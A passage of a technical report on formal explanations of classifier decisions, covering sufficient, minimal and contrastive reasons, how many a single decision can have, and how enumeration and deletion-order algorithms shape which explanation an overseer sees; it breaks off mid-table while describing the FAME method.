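# When a Model Decision Has Many Valid Explanations, Which One Should Overseers See

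## What it means for part of an input to be enough for a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain why a trained model produced a given output. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which take a list of input features, such as the fields of a loan application, and return one of a few possible decisions. A person can understand some classifiers by reading them directly, but a neural network computes its decision from a very large number of learned weights. An auditor, regulator or reviewer (the overseer) therefore normally relies on an explanation that another party (the provider) has produced.

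One kind of explanation identifies a part of the input that was enough for the decision. As long as those features keep their values, the model makes the same decision whatever the other features are. Such an explanation can be provably true of the model, but a single decision often has several that are equally valid. Some selection rule, stated or not, then determines which one the overseer sees.

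Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, show the problem on a loan rule small enough to check by hand. The lender approves an application if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education
- the applicant's credit score is over 700
- the applicant's bank balance is over 50,000

An applicant aged 30 wants an education loan, has a credit score of 750 and holds 60,000 in the bank. This applicant meets all three conditions, and exactly three irreducible sets of features were each enough for the decision: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}.

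### Sufficient, minimal and smallest reasons

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $S$ for a set of features. $S$ is a *sufficient reason* for the decision $f(x)$ if every possible input $y$ that matches $x$ on $S$ receives the same decision:

$$\forall y:\quad y_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) = f(x)$$

Four features have 16 subsets, and 13 of them are sufficient reasons for the approval. The three that fail are the empty set, {age} and {purpose}. A 30-year-old with a credit score of 600 and a balance of 10,000 is refused a car loan, and an 18-year-old with the same finances is refused an education loan. Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement because the full set of four features trivially meets it, so a provider could present the whole form as an explanation.

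A *minimal reason* is a sufficient reason that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. {credit, balance} is not minimal, because credit alone still guarantees the approval. {age, purpose} is minimal, because neither feature guarantees the approval alone. A *smallest reason* is a minimal reason with the fewest features. Here {credit} and {balance} are the smallest reasons, with one feature each, and {age, purpose} is not, because it has two. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, call the two properties subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal.

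Terms vary between papers. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced minimal reasons as "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed them for neural networks, and the name "abductive explanation" (AXp) comes from that line of work. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, used "sufficient reason" only for minimal ones and proved that every decision of a Boolean classifier has at least one. Other researchers apply the term to any sufficient set, minimal or not. The wider usage is more convenient here because it lets "sufficient" and "minimal" name separate properties.

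Oddly, the definition fixes exact values. {credit} means a credit score of exactly 750, although 701 would also have been enough. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a "general" kind of sufficient reason that puts a weaker condition on the input and so conveys more about the decision. For the loan, that reason would be "credit score over 700".

### Contrastive reasons, counterfactuals and scores

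A *contrastive reason* instead shows what could have made the decision different. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a minimal set of features whose values could change in a way that changes the decision while all other features stay the same. The loan approval has two contrastive reasons, {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}. To lose the loan, the applicant has to fail all three conditions at once, and failing the education condition requires a change in either age or purpose.

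The same paper proves a duality between the two kinds of reason. Each minimal reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, and would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. The same holds with the roles swapped, so a complete list of one kind determines the complete list of the other. In the loan example, credit and balance are each in both contrastive reasons, while age is in one and purpose is in the other. The minimal reasons are therefore credit alone, balance alone, and age together with purpose.

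A *counterfactual explanation* gives a specific changed input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. They prefer the smallest change that works, but note that several counterfactuals are usually available and that a varied set may help more than the closest one. A contrastive reason is less specific, since it names features without giving new values. It is also weaker than a counterfactual in the philosophical sense. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a contrastive reason needs only one altered input with a different decision, whereas the standard philosophical account concerns all the closest alternatives.

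An *attribution score* is a number that expresses how important a feature is to one decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, over every order in which the features' values could become known. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input and takes the scores from that model.

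If unknown features take the values of a reference applicant who meets none of the lender's conditions, the SHAP formula gives credit and balance 5/12 each, and age and purpose 1/12 each. The ranking looks sensible, but the scores do not guarantee sufficiency. For example, in a points system that requires four points for approval and awards 3, 2, 2 and 1 points for four features, the three-point feature also scores 5/12 but is not enough alone.

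### Enough over what range

The definition above is the strictest reading of "enough" because it lets the remaining features take any value, and checking it on a neural network often takes too much computation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes alternatives in which the features outside $S$ vary within a set distance of the original input, take the values of a fixed baseline, or are drawn at random from a distribution. Each alternative is weaker than the strict definition, so a reason that is sufficient under the strict definition is also sufficient under the alternatives, but it may contain features that they don't require.

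*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of the distance version. Its classifier outputs 1 when $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, and the input is (1, 1, 1). When features can take any value, the only minimal reason is all three features together. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, then $x_2 + x_3$ cannot exceed 3 while $x_1$ stays at 1, so $x_1$ alone is enough.

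The loan rule behaves in the same way. If age can vary by 5 years, credit by 60 points and balance by 15,000, with any purpose allowed, every applicant in the range is over 20, so age drops out and the minimal reasons become {purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. If the balance can vary by only 5,000 either way, it stays above 50,000 for every applicant in the range, so they all get the loan and the only minimal reason is the empty set. If age is a protected feature, on which the decision should not depend, whether it appears in any reason still depends on how wide a range the provider chose.

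With a baseline, a single test shows whether the features in $S$ are enough. Those features keep their values, the rest take the baseline's values, and $S$ is enough if the decision stays the same. Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is an 18-year-old with poor finances who wants a car loan, the loan approval keeps its three original reasons. Changing only the baseline's age to 40 replaces the reason {age, purpose} with {purpose}.

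The random version requires only that the decision stay the same with probability at least $1-\delta$. If 97% of people who apply for education loans are over 20, then {purpose} is enough at the 95% level. If the lender approves 96% of all applicants, the empty set is enough too. Drawing from real data helps avoid a problem with both of the other methods, which can mix values into inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's behaviour on those inputs may be a poor guide to ordinary cases. However, the remaining few per cent can hide the exception that an overseer is looking for.

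Some combinations of input values cannot occur, and excluding them from the check can change which parts of an input count as enough. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that when impossible inputs are excluded, each minimal reason either stays minimal or can be shortened to a new minimal reason. In their example, a company shortlists a student for having taken probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Students may not take artificial intelligence without probability, so the reason no longer needs to include probability.

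As a side effect, a minimal reason can name a feature that the classifier ignores, as Cooper and Amgoud (2024) found in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. Suppose the loan form also records whether the applicant has a premium account, which the rule never uses. If the bank gives premium accounts only to people with balances above 50,000, then {premium account} guarantees approval among possible applicants. Cooper and Amgoud would discard a reason if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. That removes the ignored feature in their own two-valued example. It would not remove {premium account} here, because {balance} fixes the balance at exactly 60,000 and so covers only some of the premium customers.

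All these variants assume inputs with a fixed number of fields, where the complete input is always enough. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that even the complete input may not be enough for text and graphs, because one input can be contained in another that has a different label. For example, "great" is a positive review but "not great" is a negative one, so if an explanation is a piece of text, the whole of the first review is not enough. They found such pairs in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment. Some explanation always passes a weaker test, which only deletes everything outside the explanation, but on some tasks that explanation carries no information about the classifier.

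### What one reason entitles a person to conclude

Suppose the provider shows the loan applicant only {age, purpose}. According to Biradar and colleagues, the applicant can infer only that age and purpose played a big role.

The definitions support more exact claims than "a big role". Anyone aged 30 who wants an education loan gets it, whatever their credit score and balance. The model also depends on both age and purpose. Age alone is not enough, so some 30-year-old with another purpose is refused, and changing only that person's purpose to education would get them approved. The same argument applies to age, since purpose alone is not enough either. But this doesn't show that either feature made a difference to this applicant, whose credit score would have secured the loan even at 18 and for a car.

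The applicant cannot tell whether credit mattered. A lender whose only rule was the education condition could give the same explanation without using credit at all. The applicant also cannot rank the features. Biradar and colleagues observe that credit is arguably more relevant than age because it forms a reason by itself, but nobody who sees only {age, purpose} could know that. Nor does the explanation reveal the age threshold or the number of other reasons, which can be very large.

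Darwiche and Hirth therefore allow the statement that a model decided "because" of some features only when those features are the sole minimal reason. In their college admissions example, Susan gets in because she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average. Greg passed the exam, had applied before and has work experience. Either of the last two was enough alongside the exam, so the most one can say is that he got in because he passed the exam and either had applied before or has work experience. The loan approval is harder to explain than Greg's admission, since its three minimal reasons have no feature in common. When a 30-year-old with a credit score of 650 and a balance of 40,000 is refused a car loan, the refusal has one minimal reason, {purpose, credit, balance}, so the lender may say "because" of those features.

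### Three sources of multiple explanations

Researchers use "explanation multiplicity" for more than one phenomenon. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the term whenever several explanations of the same case appear equally plausible, whatever their source. The explanations can come from three sources, which call for different responses.

In the loan example, a single model has three minimal reasons for its decision. They do not contradict each other, and all of them are faithful, meaning true of how the model decides. They may differ in how plausible they are, meaning how convincing a person finds them. For example, a loan officer may well accept {credit} but doubt {age, purpose}. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

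Different methods applied to one model can also give conflicting answers, and some of those answers may be wrong. SHAP and LIME may rank the features of the same decision differently, and analysts who search a network for a circuit, the subset of internal components that produces some behaviour, may find different circuits.

Finally, many models may fit the data equally well. If nearly everyone with over 50,000 in the bank also has a credit score over 700, a rule without the balance condition would match past decisions almost perfectly, and under that rule {balance} would no longer be a reason for any decision. The set of near-best models is called the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same decision on different features. It measures this by comparing attribution scores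 across models, but cautions that different scores do not prove different mechanisms.

Experiments can partly separate the last two sources. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares retraining the model with new random seeds while keeping the explainer fixed to rerunning the explainer with new seeds on a fixed model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while rerunning SHAP generally caused more on two larger ones. The design does not isolate every effect of SHAP's internal sampling, however. More training data might make the model more stable, and more samples might make SHAP more stable, but neither would reduce the number of reasons for the loan approval, because all three follow from the rule itself.

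## How many minimal reasons one decision can have

The loan approval has three minimal reasons. With four features, it could have had up to six, because no minimal reason contains another. If one did, the larger would still guarantee the decision without its extra features, so it would not be minimal.

In 1928 the mathematician Emanuel Sperner found how large a collection of subsets of $n$ things can be if no subset in it contains another. Applied to minimal reasons, his theorem gives

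$$\text{number of minimal reasons} \;\le\; \binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

The right-hand side is the number of ways to choose half of the features, rounding down if $n$ is odd. To prove the bound, suppose we start from the empty set and add the features one at a time until all $n$ are in. There are $n!$ possible orders. A particular set of $k$ features is formed in $k!\,(n-k)!$ of them, a share of $1/\binom{n}{k}$. Two minimal reasons can never be formed in the same order, because one would then contain the other and so would not be minimal. The shares of all the minimal reasons therefore add up to at most 1. Each share is at least $1/\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$, so there are at most $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ minimal reasons.

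If a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of four separate conditions, an applicant who meets all four has six minimal reasons for approval, one for each pair of conditions. Six is the most that any decision based on four such conditions can have.

### A single neuron can reach the limit

A simple neuron in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a neuron has 11 inputs that are each 0 or 1, every weight is 1 and the threshold is 6, so the neuron takes a majority vote. If all 11 inputs are 1, any six of them guarantee the output and no five do. The minimal reasons are the sets of six inputs, and there are $\binom{11}{6} = 462$ of them, which is Sperner's limit. With 21 inputs there are 352,716, and with 101 inputs about $2 \times 10^{29}$. All of these reasons are the same size, so a provider who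 promised to show a smallest reason could still pick any of them.

The weights don't have to be equal. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of a neuron that outputs 1 when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$. When $A$ and $B$ are 1 and $C$ is 0, any two of the three inputs guarantee the output, but no single one does. The decision therefore has three minimal reasons, the most possible with three features.

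Most inputs to the majority neuron give far fewer minimal reasons than the limit. When $m$ of the 11 inputs are in the majority, the decision has $\binom{m}{6}$ minimal reasons. This is 1 when the vote is six to five, 7 when it is seven to four and 28 when it is eight to three. Across all 2,048 possible inputs the median is 7. Only the two unanimous votes reach 462, so the provider has the widest choice of explanations when the decision is most clear-cut. With 101 inputs the median is 24,804, which is too many for anyone to read but far below the maximum of $2 \times 10^{29}$.

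### Shallow decision trees

A decision tree asks about one feature at a time and follows the answers down a path until it reaches a decision. People often regard trees as easy to interpret, since the features on the path are always enough for the decision. But Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that even shallow trees can have exponentially many minimal reasons for some decisions. Their trees have $n$ features and ask at most $\log_2(n+1)$ questions on any path, and the number of reasons can be at least

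$$\left\lfloor \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{(n+1)/2} \right\rfloor$$

With 63 features, that means six questions and at least 431,439 reasons.

The extra reasons come from branches that the input never took. Suppose every question in the tree is about a different feature, a yes to the last question on each path leads to approval, and the applicant answers yes to every question. A minimal reason can fix the first feature and include a minimal reason from the branch it leads to. It can also leave the first feature free and include a minimal reason from each of the two branches, so that both lead to approval. If each branch has $N$ minimal reasons, there are $N$ of the first kind and $N^2$ of the second, so the whole tree has $N + N^2$. A single question has one minimal reason, so trees with two, three, four, five and six questions per path have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 minimal reasons.

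Audemard and colleagues use "sufficient reason" for what this report calls a minimal reason, and "minimal sufficient reason" for one with the fewest features. In their example, a decision tree identifies a plant as a Cattleya orchid, and the decision has two minimal reasons, one with two features and one with three. They call both "sufficient reasons", but only the one with two features is a "minimal sufficient reason".

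They also prove that smallest reasons can be exponentially numerous. A tree with $n$ features, where $n$ is odd, can have $2^{(n-1)/2}$ of them for one decision, or 1,024 with 21 features. (The paper prints the exponent as $\sqrt{n-1}$, apparently by mistake, since this doesn't give a whole number for three features.)

### Measured counts

These proofs concern trees built to have many reasons. To study trees learned from data, Audemard and colleagues trained ten trees on each of 90 standard datasets and examined up to 100 random decisions per tree. The table shows their results for five datasets.

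| Dataset | Minimal reasons, median | Minimal reasons, most | Smallest reasons, median | Smallest reasons, most | Contrastive reasons, median | Contrastive reasons, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 444 | 2 | 21 | 13 | 33 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 2 | 144 | 54 | 145 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 15,712 | 2.5 billion | 4 | 384 | 50 | 107 |
| MNIST (digits 3 and 8) | 14,849,376 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 32 | 3,072 | 62 | 107 |
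| Lending loan | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.4 × 10³⁰ | 3 | 192 | 157 | 311 |

A typical Compas decision has 16 minimal reasons, few enough for an overseer to read, while a typical lending decision has hundreds of trillions. The paper reports detailed figures for only 12 of the 90 datasets, chosen from those with many cases or many features, so the table probably overstates the usual number of reasons. A decision has far fewer smallest reasons than minimal reasons, but usually still more than one.

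A large number of minimal reasons matters more when the reasons are very different, as they sometimes are. One MNIST image had 482,185,073,664 minimal reasons, and Audemard and colleagues show two that differ in many pixels.

Counts for other models have been much lower. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, listed every minimal reason for decisions by boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees. The average per decision ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59.2 on German credit data. On Spambase the average was 8.1, compared with a median of 15,712 for the single trees in the table.

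The two Spambase results differ in both the kind of model and the features used. Ignatiev and colleagues kept only ten words per email to make the search manageable, while the single trees used about 265 yes-or-no features. Ten features can give at most 252 minimal reasons. The number of reasons therefore depends partly on how finely someone divided the input into features before any explanation was computed.

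Even a very short list of minimal reasons can leave an overseer with a choice. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) describes a boosted tree that predicts a person earns less than $50,000. The prediction has exactly two minimal reasons: education with weekly hours, and education with marital status. Both have two features, so an overseer can't choose between them by size.

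Some published counts come from a stand-in for the model. *Symbolic Explanations for Multi-Label Classification* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that give each input several yes-or-no labels at once. It reports 13,116 to 38,620 minimal reasons for Yelp restaurant reviews, averaging 23,167, and 11,292 to 12,621 for a version of MNIST with extra labels such as "odd" and "prime".

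To get these numbers, they fitted a separate random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) for each label, to imitate the classifier within a set radius of the input being explained. The radius was 60 for Yelp, which has 671 features, and 150 for MNIST, which has 784. They then listed the reasons for each forest and averaged over the labels. The forests matched the original classifier about 93% of the time on Yelp and 94% on MNIST, so a reason that is provably enough for the forest may not be enough for the classifier. The averages are also per label. A reason for the whole decision combines one reason from each label, so a decision can have many more reasons than a single label does. On a film dataset with only 30 features, the average was about 42.

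In *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022), the same group, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, trained binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, to recognise handwritten digits. They again measured each network indirectly by imitating it with a random forest, this time within a radius of 250. They counted the sets of pixels that would change the decision if flipped, which are contrastive reasons, not minimal ones. The average was 4,846 for the network that recognises the digit 8 and 99,174 for the one that recognises 5. Some searches hit a ten-minute limit, so the full numbers may be higher.

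Some methods work on the network itself. Shi and colleagues turn each neuron of a binary network into a small logical circuit, join the circuits and compile the result into a form that a computer can query quickly. Their method can handle neurons with hundreds of features, up from dozens with an earlier method. *BDD4BNN* (2021) encodes binarised networks as decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches can merge, and uses the diagrams to compute minimal reasons. Other methods find only one minimal reason. The procedure in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), for example, removes features one by one until those left form a minimal reason.

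### How a few contrastive reasons produce many minimal ones

The largest number of contrastive reasons is in the tens or hundreds on every dataset in the table, even where there are trillions of minimal reasons. The duality between the two kinds of reason explains how this can happen.

A set of features guarantees the decision if no change to the other features can alter it. This holds exactly when the other features do not include a complete contrastive reason, so the set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Mathematicians call such a set a *hitting set*. The minimal reasons are the minimal hitting sets, those that would miss a contrastive reason if they lost any feature.

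The argument also works in reverse. Changing a set of features can alter the decision only if the set includes at least one feature from every minimal reason. The contrastive reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faults in systems.

The loan approval has the contrastive reasons {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}. Of the nine ways to choose one feature from each, three give the minimal reasons. The other six give sets that are not minimal, because each contains credit or balance plus another feature.

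In the other direction, choosing one feature from each of {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance} gives only two combinations, which are the two contrastive reasons.

The number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of contrastive reasons. If a decision has 20 contrastive reasons, each a pair of features and none overlapping, every minimal reason takes one feature from each pair. The decision then has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, minimal reasons, although an overseer could read the 20 pairs in a minute.

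A decision tree can't have more contrastive reasons for a decision than it has paths. Each path that leads to a different decision gives one candidate, made up of the features on that path whose values in the input don't match it. The contrastive reasons are the candidates that don't contain a smaller one. Audemard and colleagues prove that a computer can find them all in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

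This doesn't hold for every model. When all its inputs are 1, the majority neuron has 462 minimal reasons and also 462 contrastive ones, because changing any six inputs reverses the decision. In the boosted-tree experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, contrastive reasons slightly outnumbered minimal ones on all six datasets. On German credit data, the averages were 66.8 contrastive reasons and 59.2 minimal ones.

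### Listing the reasons one by one

The duality also provides a way to list all the reasons. The method comes from an algorithm called MARCO, which researchers developed to find conflicts in sets of constraints that cannot all hold at once. In the version that Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey use, the computer keeps a list of the minimal reasons and a list of the contrastive reasons that it has found so far. Both start empty. It then repeats these steps:

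1. Find a minimal hitting set of the known minimal reasons that is not already on the contrastive list. If there isn't one, stop.
2. Check whether any change to the features in this set, with all others fixed, can alter the decision.
3. If it can, add the set to the contrastive list.
4. If it can't, the remaining features are enough for the decision. Remove features from them one at a time, keeping the decision guaranteed, until no more can go. Add the result to the list of minimal reasons.

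The table shows a run on the loan approval. In step 4, the computer tries to remove age first, then purpose, credit and balance.

| Round | Features allowed to change | Can the decision change? | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | No | Minimal reason {balance} |
| 2 | balance | No | Minimal reason {credit} |
| 3 | credit, balance | No | Minimal reason {age, purpose} |
| 4 | age, credit, balance | Yes | Contrastive reason {age, credit, balance} |
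| 5 | purpose, credit, balance | Yes | Contrastive reason {purpose, credit, balance} |

In the sixth round no new hitting set exists, so the search ends.

A set that passes the check in step 2 needs no shrinking. If it lost any feature, it would miss one of the known minimal reasons, and that reason would keep the decision the same. The final list is also complete. If the search had missed a minimal reason, the features outside that reason would include at least one from every reason on the list, because no minimal reason contains another. Those features would therefore include a hitting set that the computer had already checked, and changing that set can alter the decision. But this is impossible, because the missed reason would still be intact and would keep the decision the same.

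MARCO can also run with the roles swapped, proposing candidate minimal reasons and finding contrastive reasons along the way. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2023) compared the two versions on 75 decisions by boosted trees, whose inputs were images of 10 by 10 pixels and short texts such as headlines and tweets. When the search targeted minimal reasons, a complete list took 3,255 seconds on average (about 54 minutes), with a range from 2 to 29,191 seconds (about eight hours). The average was 19,312 seconds (more than five hours) when the search targeted contrastive reasons.

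The slower version found fewer minimal reasons in a given time, but they were more varied, so early on they gave a better estimate of how often each feature appears in the full set. Yu, Farr and colleagues therefore built a third version that starts by targeting contrastive reasons and later switches. It took 3,510 seconds on average.

These differences matter when someone stops MARCO early, which is possible at any time. The reasons found by then are all valid. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey used the results of a two-hour run in place of the full set. An overseer who receives a partial list can't tell from it how many reasons are missing. The reasons it includes depend on the version of the algorithm, the order in which it removed features and when it stopped.

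Listing every minimal reason is much easier for small problems. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, it took between 0.1 and 17 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

### Counting without listing

One of the lending decisions had $9.4 \times 10^{30}$ minimal reasons, too many for any computer to list. Audemard and colleagues counted them by writing a logical formula with exactly one solution for each minimal reason, then compiling it into a circuit that lets a program count the solutions quickly. The median time was at most one second on 87 of the 90 datasets. On the other three, between 15% and 34% of the decisions hit the 100-second limit.

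There is no guarantee that this will work, because the circuit can become exponentially large. Nor is there any known method that is always fast, even when all the contrastive reasons are available and each contains only two features. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who provide:

- a payslip or a tax return
- a tax return or a bank statement
- a bank statement or a reference

For an applicant who provides all four documents, the contrastive reasons are these three pairs. If each document is a point and each pair is a line between two points, a minimal reason is a set of points that touches every line, where removing any point would leave some line untouched. Graph theorists call this a minimal vertex cover. The three minimal reasons here are {tax return, bank statement}, {tax return, reference} and {payslip, bank statement}.

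Any such drawing corresponds to a lending rule of this kind, so a fast way to count minimal reasons would also be a fast way to count minimal vertex covers. Yu, Farr and colleagues point out that counting minimal vertex covers is "#P-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check individually. Computer scientists generally consider this stronger evidence of difficulty than the better-known label "NP-hard". Yu, Farr and colleagues argue that working out what share of the minimal reasons contains a given feature is equally hard.

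These results concern the worst case and don't rule out fast counting for particular models. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) stores all the minimal reasons of a yes-or-no model in one decision diagram instead of listing them. For each feature, the diagram records whether a reason includes it and, if so, with what value. Many reasons can share the same parts of the diagram, so it can be much smaller than a list.

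To build the diagram, their program considers one feature at a time. It leaves the feature out of reasons that work for both of the feature's values and includes it in reasons that work for only one. It can then filter the diagram for reasons that apply to certain inputs, and filtering for a single input leaves exactly the minimal reasons for the decision on that input. Earlier tools listed every reason before filtering, which limited them to small problems. The new method still requires first turning the model itself into a decision diagram, a kind of compilation that Boumazouza and colleagues consider hardly practical for large models.

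## Taking the first reason found, or searching for the smallest

Most tools for explaining neural networks find one minimal reason for a decision and stop, rather than listing them all. The usual method is the *deletion algorithm*, which starts with the full set of features and tests them one at a time. It drops a feature if the remaining ones would still guarantee the decision, and keeps it otherwise.

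One pass is enough to produce a minimal reason. The program keeps a feature only if the decision could change without it. Freeing more features later can only give the decision more ways to change, so a kept feature never becomes unnecessary. An input with $n$ features therefore takes $n$ checks.

Operations researchers used the same idea in 1991 to find conflicting constraints, and Ignatiev and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018. The hard part is the check. A person can do it for the loan rule by reading the three conditions, but a neural network requires a *verifier*, a program that either finds an allowed input with a different decision or proves that none exists.

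The table shows the algorithm on the loan approval, run in two different orders.

| Step | Order A | Result | Order B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age | dropped | credit | dropped |
| 2 | purpose | dropped | balance | dropped |
| 3 | credit | dropped | age | kept |
| 4 | balance | kept | purpose | kept |
| Reason found | | {balance} | | {age, purpose} |

The two runs use the same model, applicant and algorithm, differing only in deletion order, yet the reasons they produce have no feature in common.

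### Every minimal reason has an order that produces it

The program will output any given minimal reason $R$ if it tries removing all the features outside $R$ before any of those in $R$. While it tries the outside features, the set still contains all of $R$, which guarantees the decision, so the program removes every one of them. That leaves exactly $R$, and since $R$ is minimal, the program can't remove any more features.

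Whoever chooses the order therefore determines the explanation. A provider who wants to show a particular minimal reason can always find an order that produces it.

A provider who knows none of the reasons can still keep a particular feature out of the explanation by having the program try removing it first, unless that feature is in every minimal reason. Getting a feature into the explanation is harder, because the program may drop even the feature it tries last. If it tries removing purpose, credit, balance and age in that order, it drops purpose and credit, keeps balance, and then drops age because balance alone is enough.

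An overseer with access to the model can check a reason without knowing the order in which the algorithm tested the features. One check shows whether the reason is sufficient, and one more per feature shows whether it is minimal. But every minimal reason passes these checks, so the overseer cannot tell from them whether the provider ran the algorithm once or ran it a hundred times and chose the reason it preferred.

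Ignatiev and colleagues found that the order in which their program tried pixels affected the reasons it gave for a network's decisions on images of handwritten digits. When the program went from the top left corner to the bottom right, the reasons it found for a 1 and a 3 lay in the bottom part of the image. The researchers considered these reasons logically correct but not much of a hint as to why the network had recognised the digit. The program found different reasons for the same two decisions when it tried the pixels furthest from the centre first, or the dark pixels first.

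### A random order is not a fair draw

Choosing the order at random does not give each reason an equal chance. The four loan features have 24 possible orders. The program finds {age, purpose} only if it tries removing both credit and balance before either of the other two, which happens in 4 of the 24. Credit and balance play identical roles in the rule, so the program finds {credit} in 10 of the remaining orders and {balance} in the other 10. The probabilities are therefore 1/6 for {age, purpose} and 5/12 each for {credit} and {balance}.

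The program tends to return longer reasons less often because it has more chances to remove one of their features. If a decision has one minimal reason with a single feature and another with ten different features, the program returns the longer one only when it tries removing the single feature before any of the other ten, which happens in one of every eleven possible orders.

Reasons of the same size can also differ in how likely they are to come out. In the earlier example of the lender that asks for documents, all three minimal reasons contain two documents. {tax return, bank statement} comes out only if the program tries the payslip before the tax return and the reference before the bank statement, which happens in 6 of the 24 possible orders. The other two reasons, {tax return, reference} and {payslip, bank statement}, come out in 9 orders each.

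### How current tools choose the order

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) orders pixels by sensitivity. The program changes one pixel at a time, by blanking it or reversing its brightness, and measures how far the network's confidence in its decision falls. It then runs the deletion algorithm starting with the pixels that had the least effect, to try to drop as many as possible before reaching the ones that matter.

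The sensitivity order produces smaller reasons than a random order. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the reasons averaged 180.6 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294.2 with a random one. The gap was narrower on traffic signs, where the averages were 357.0 and 383.5.

Sensitivity is less helpful when a decision has several separate reasons. The loan is still approved if any one feature changes, because at least two of the three conditions still hold. Unless the model also outputs a confidence score, all four features have a sensitivity of zero, and their order depends on how the program breaks ties.

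Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, compared three pixel orders on MNIST. Reasons averaged 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 with an order based on SHAP scores and 231 when the program went through the pixels in sequence.

The paper's main contribution is a faster check. The program merges neurons that behave alike into a much smaller network and tracks the largest error the merging could cause. If a set of pixels guarantees the decision in the small network even with that error, it also guarantees the decision in the original. If the check fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the original network also changes its decision, the pixel stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the small network was too crude, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

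The method cut the average time by 41% on MNIST and 56% on traffic signs. Given enough time, it finds the same reason as the ordinary deletion algorithm run with the same order, so it speeds up the search without changing who controls the result.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove the order altogether. They describe a "circular dependency" in which choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

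FAME tries to drop many pixels at once. It can't do this by checking each one separately, because features that can be dropped individually may not be safe to drop together. In the loan example, any one of the four features can be dropped, but not all four. FAME instead calculates the most that changing each pixel could help a competing class overtake the network's decision. It can drop a group of pixels if, for every competing class, these amounts add up to no more than the lead that class would have to overcome.

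To build the group, the program repeatedly adds the pixel that uses the smallest share of any budget. The paper illustrates this with two competing classes and three pixels:

| Pixel | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

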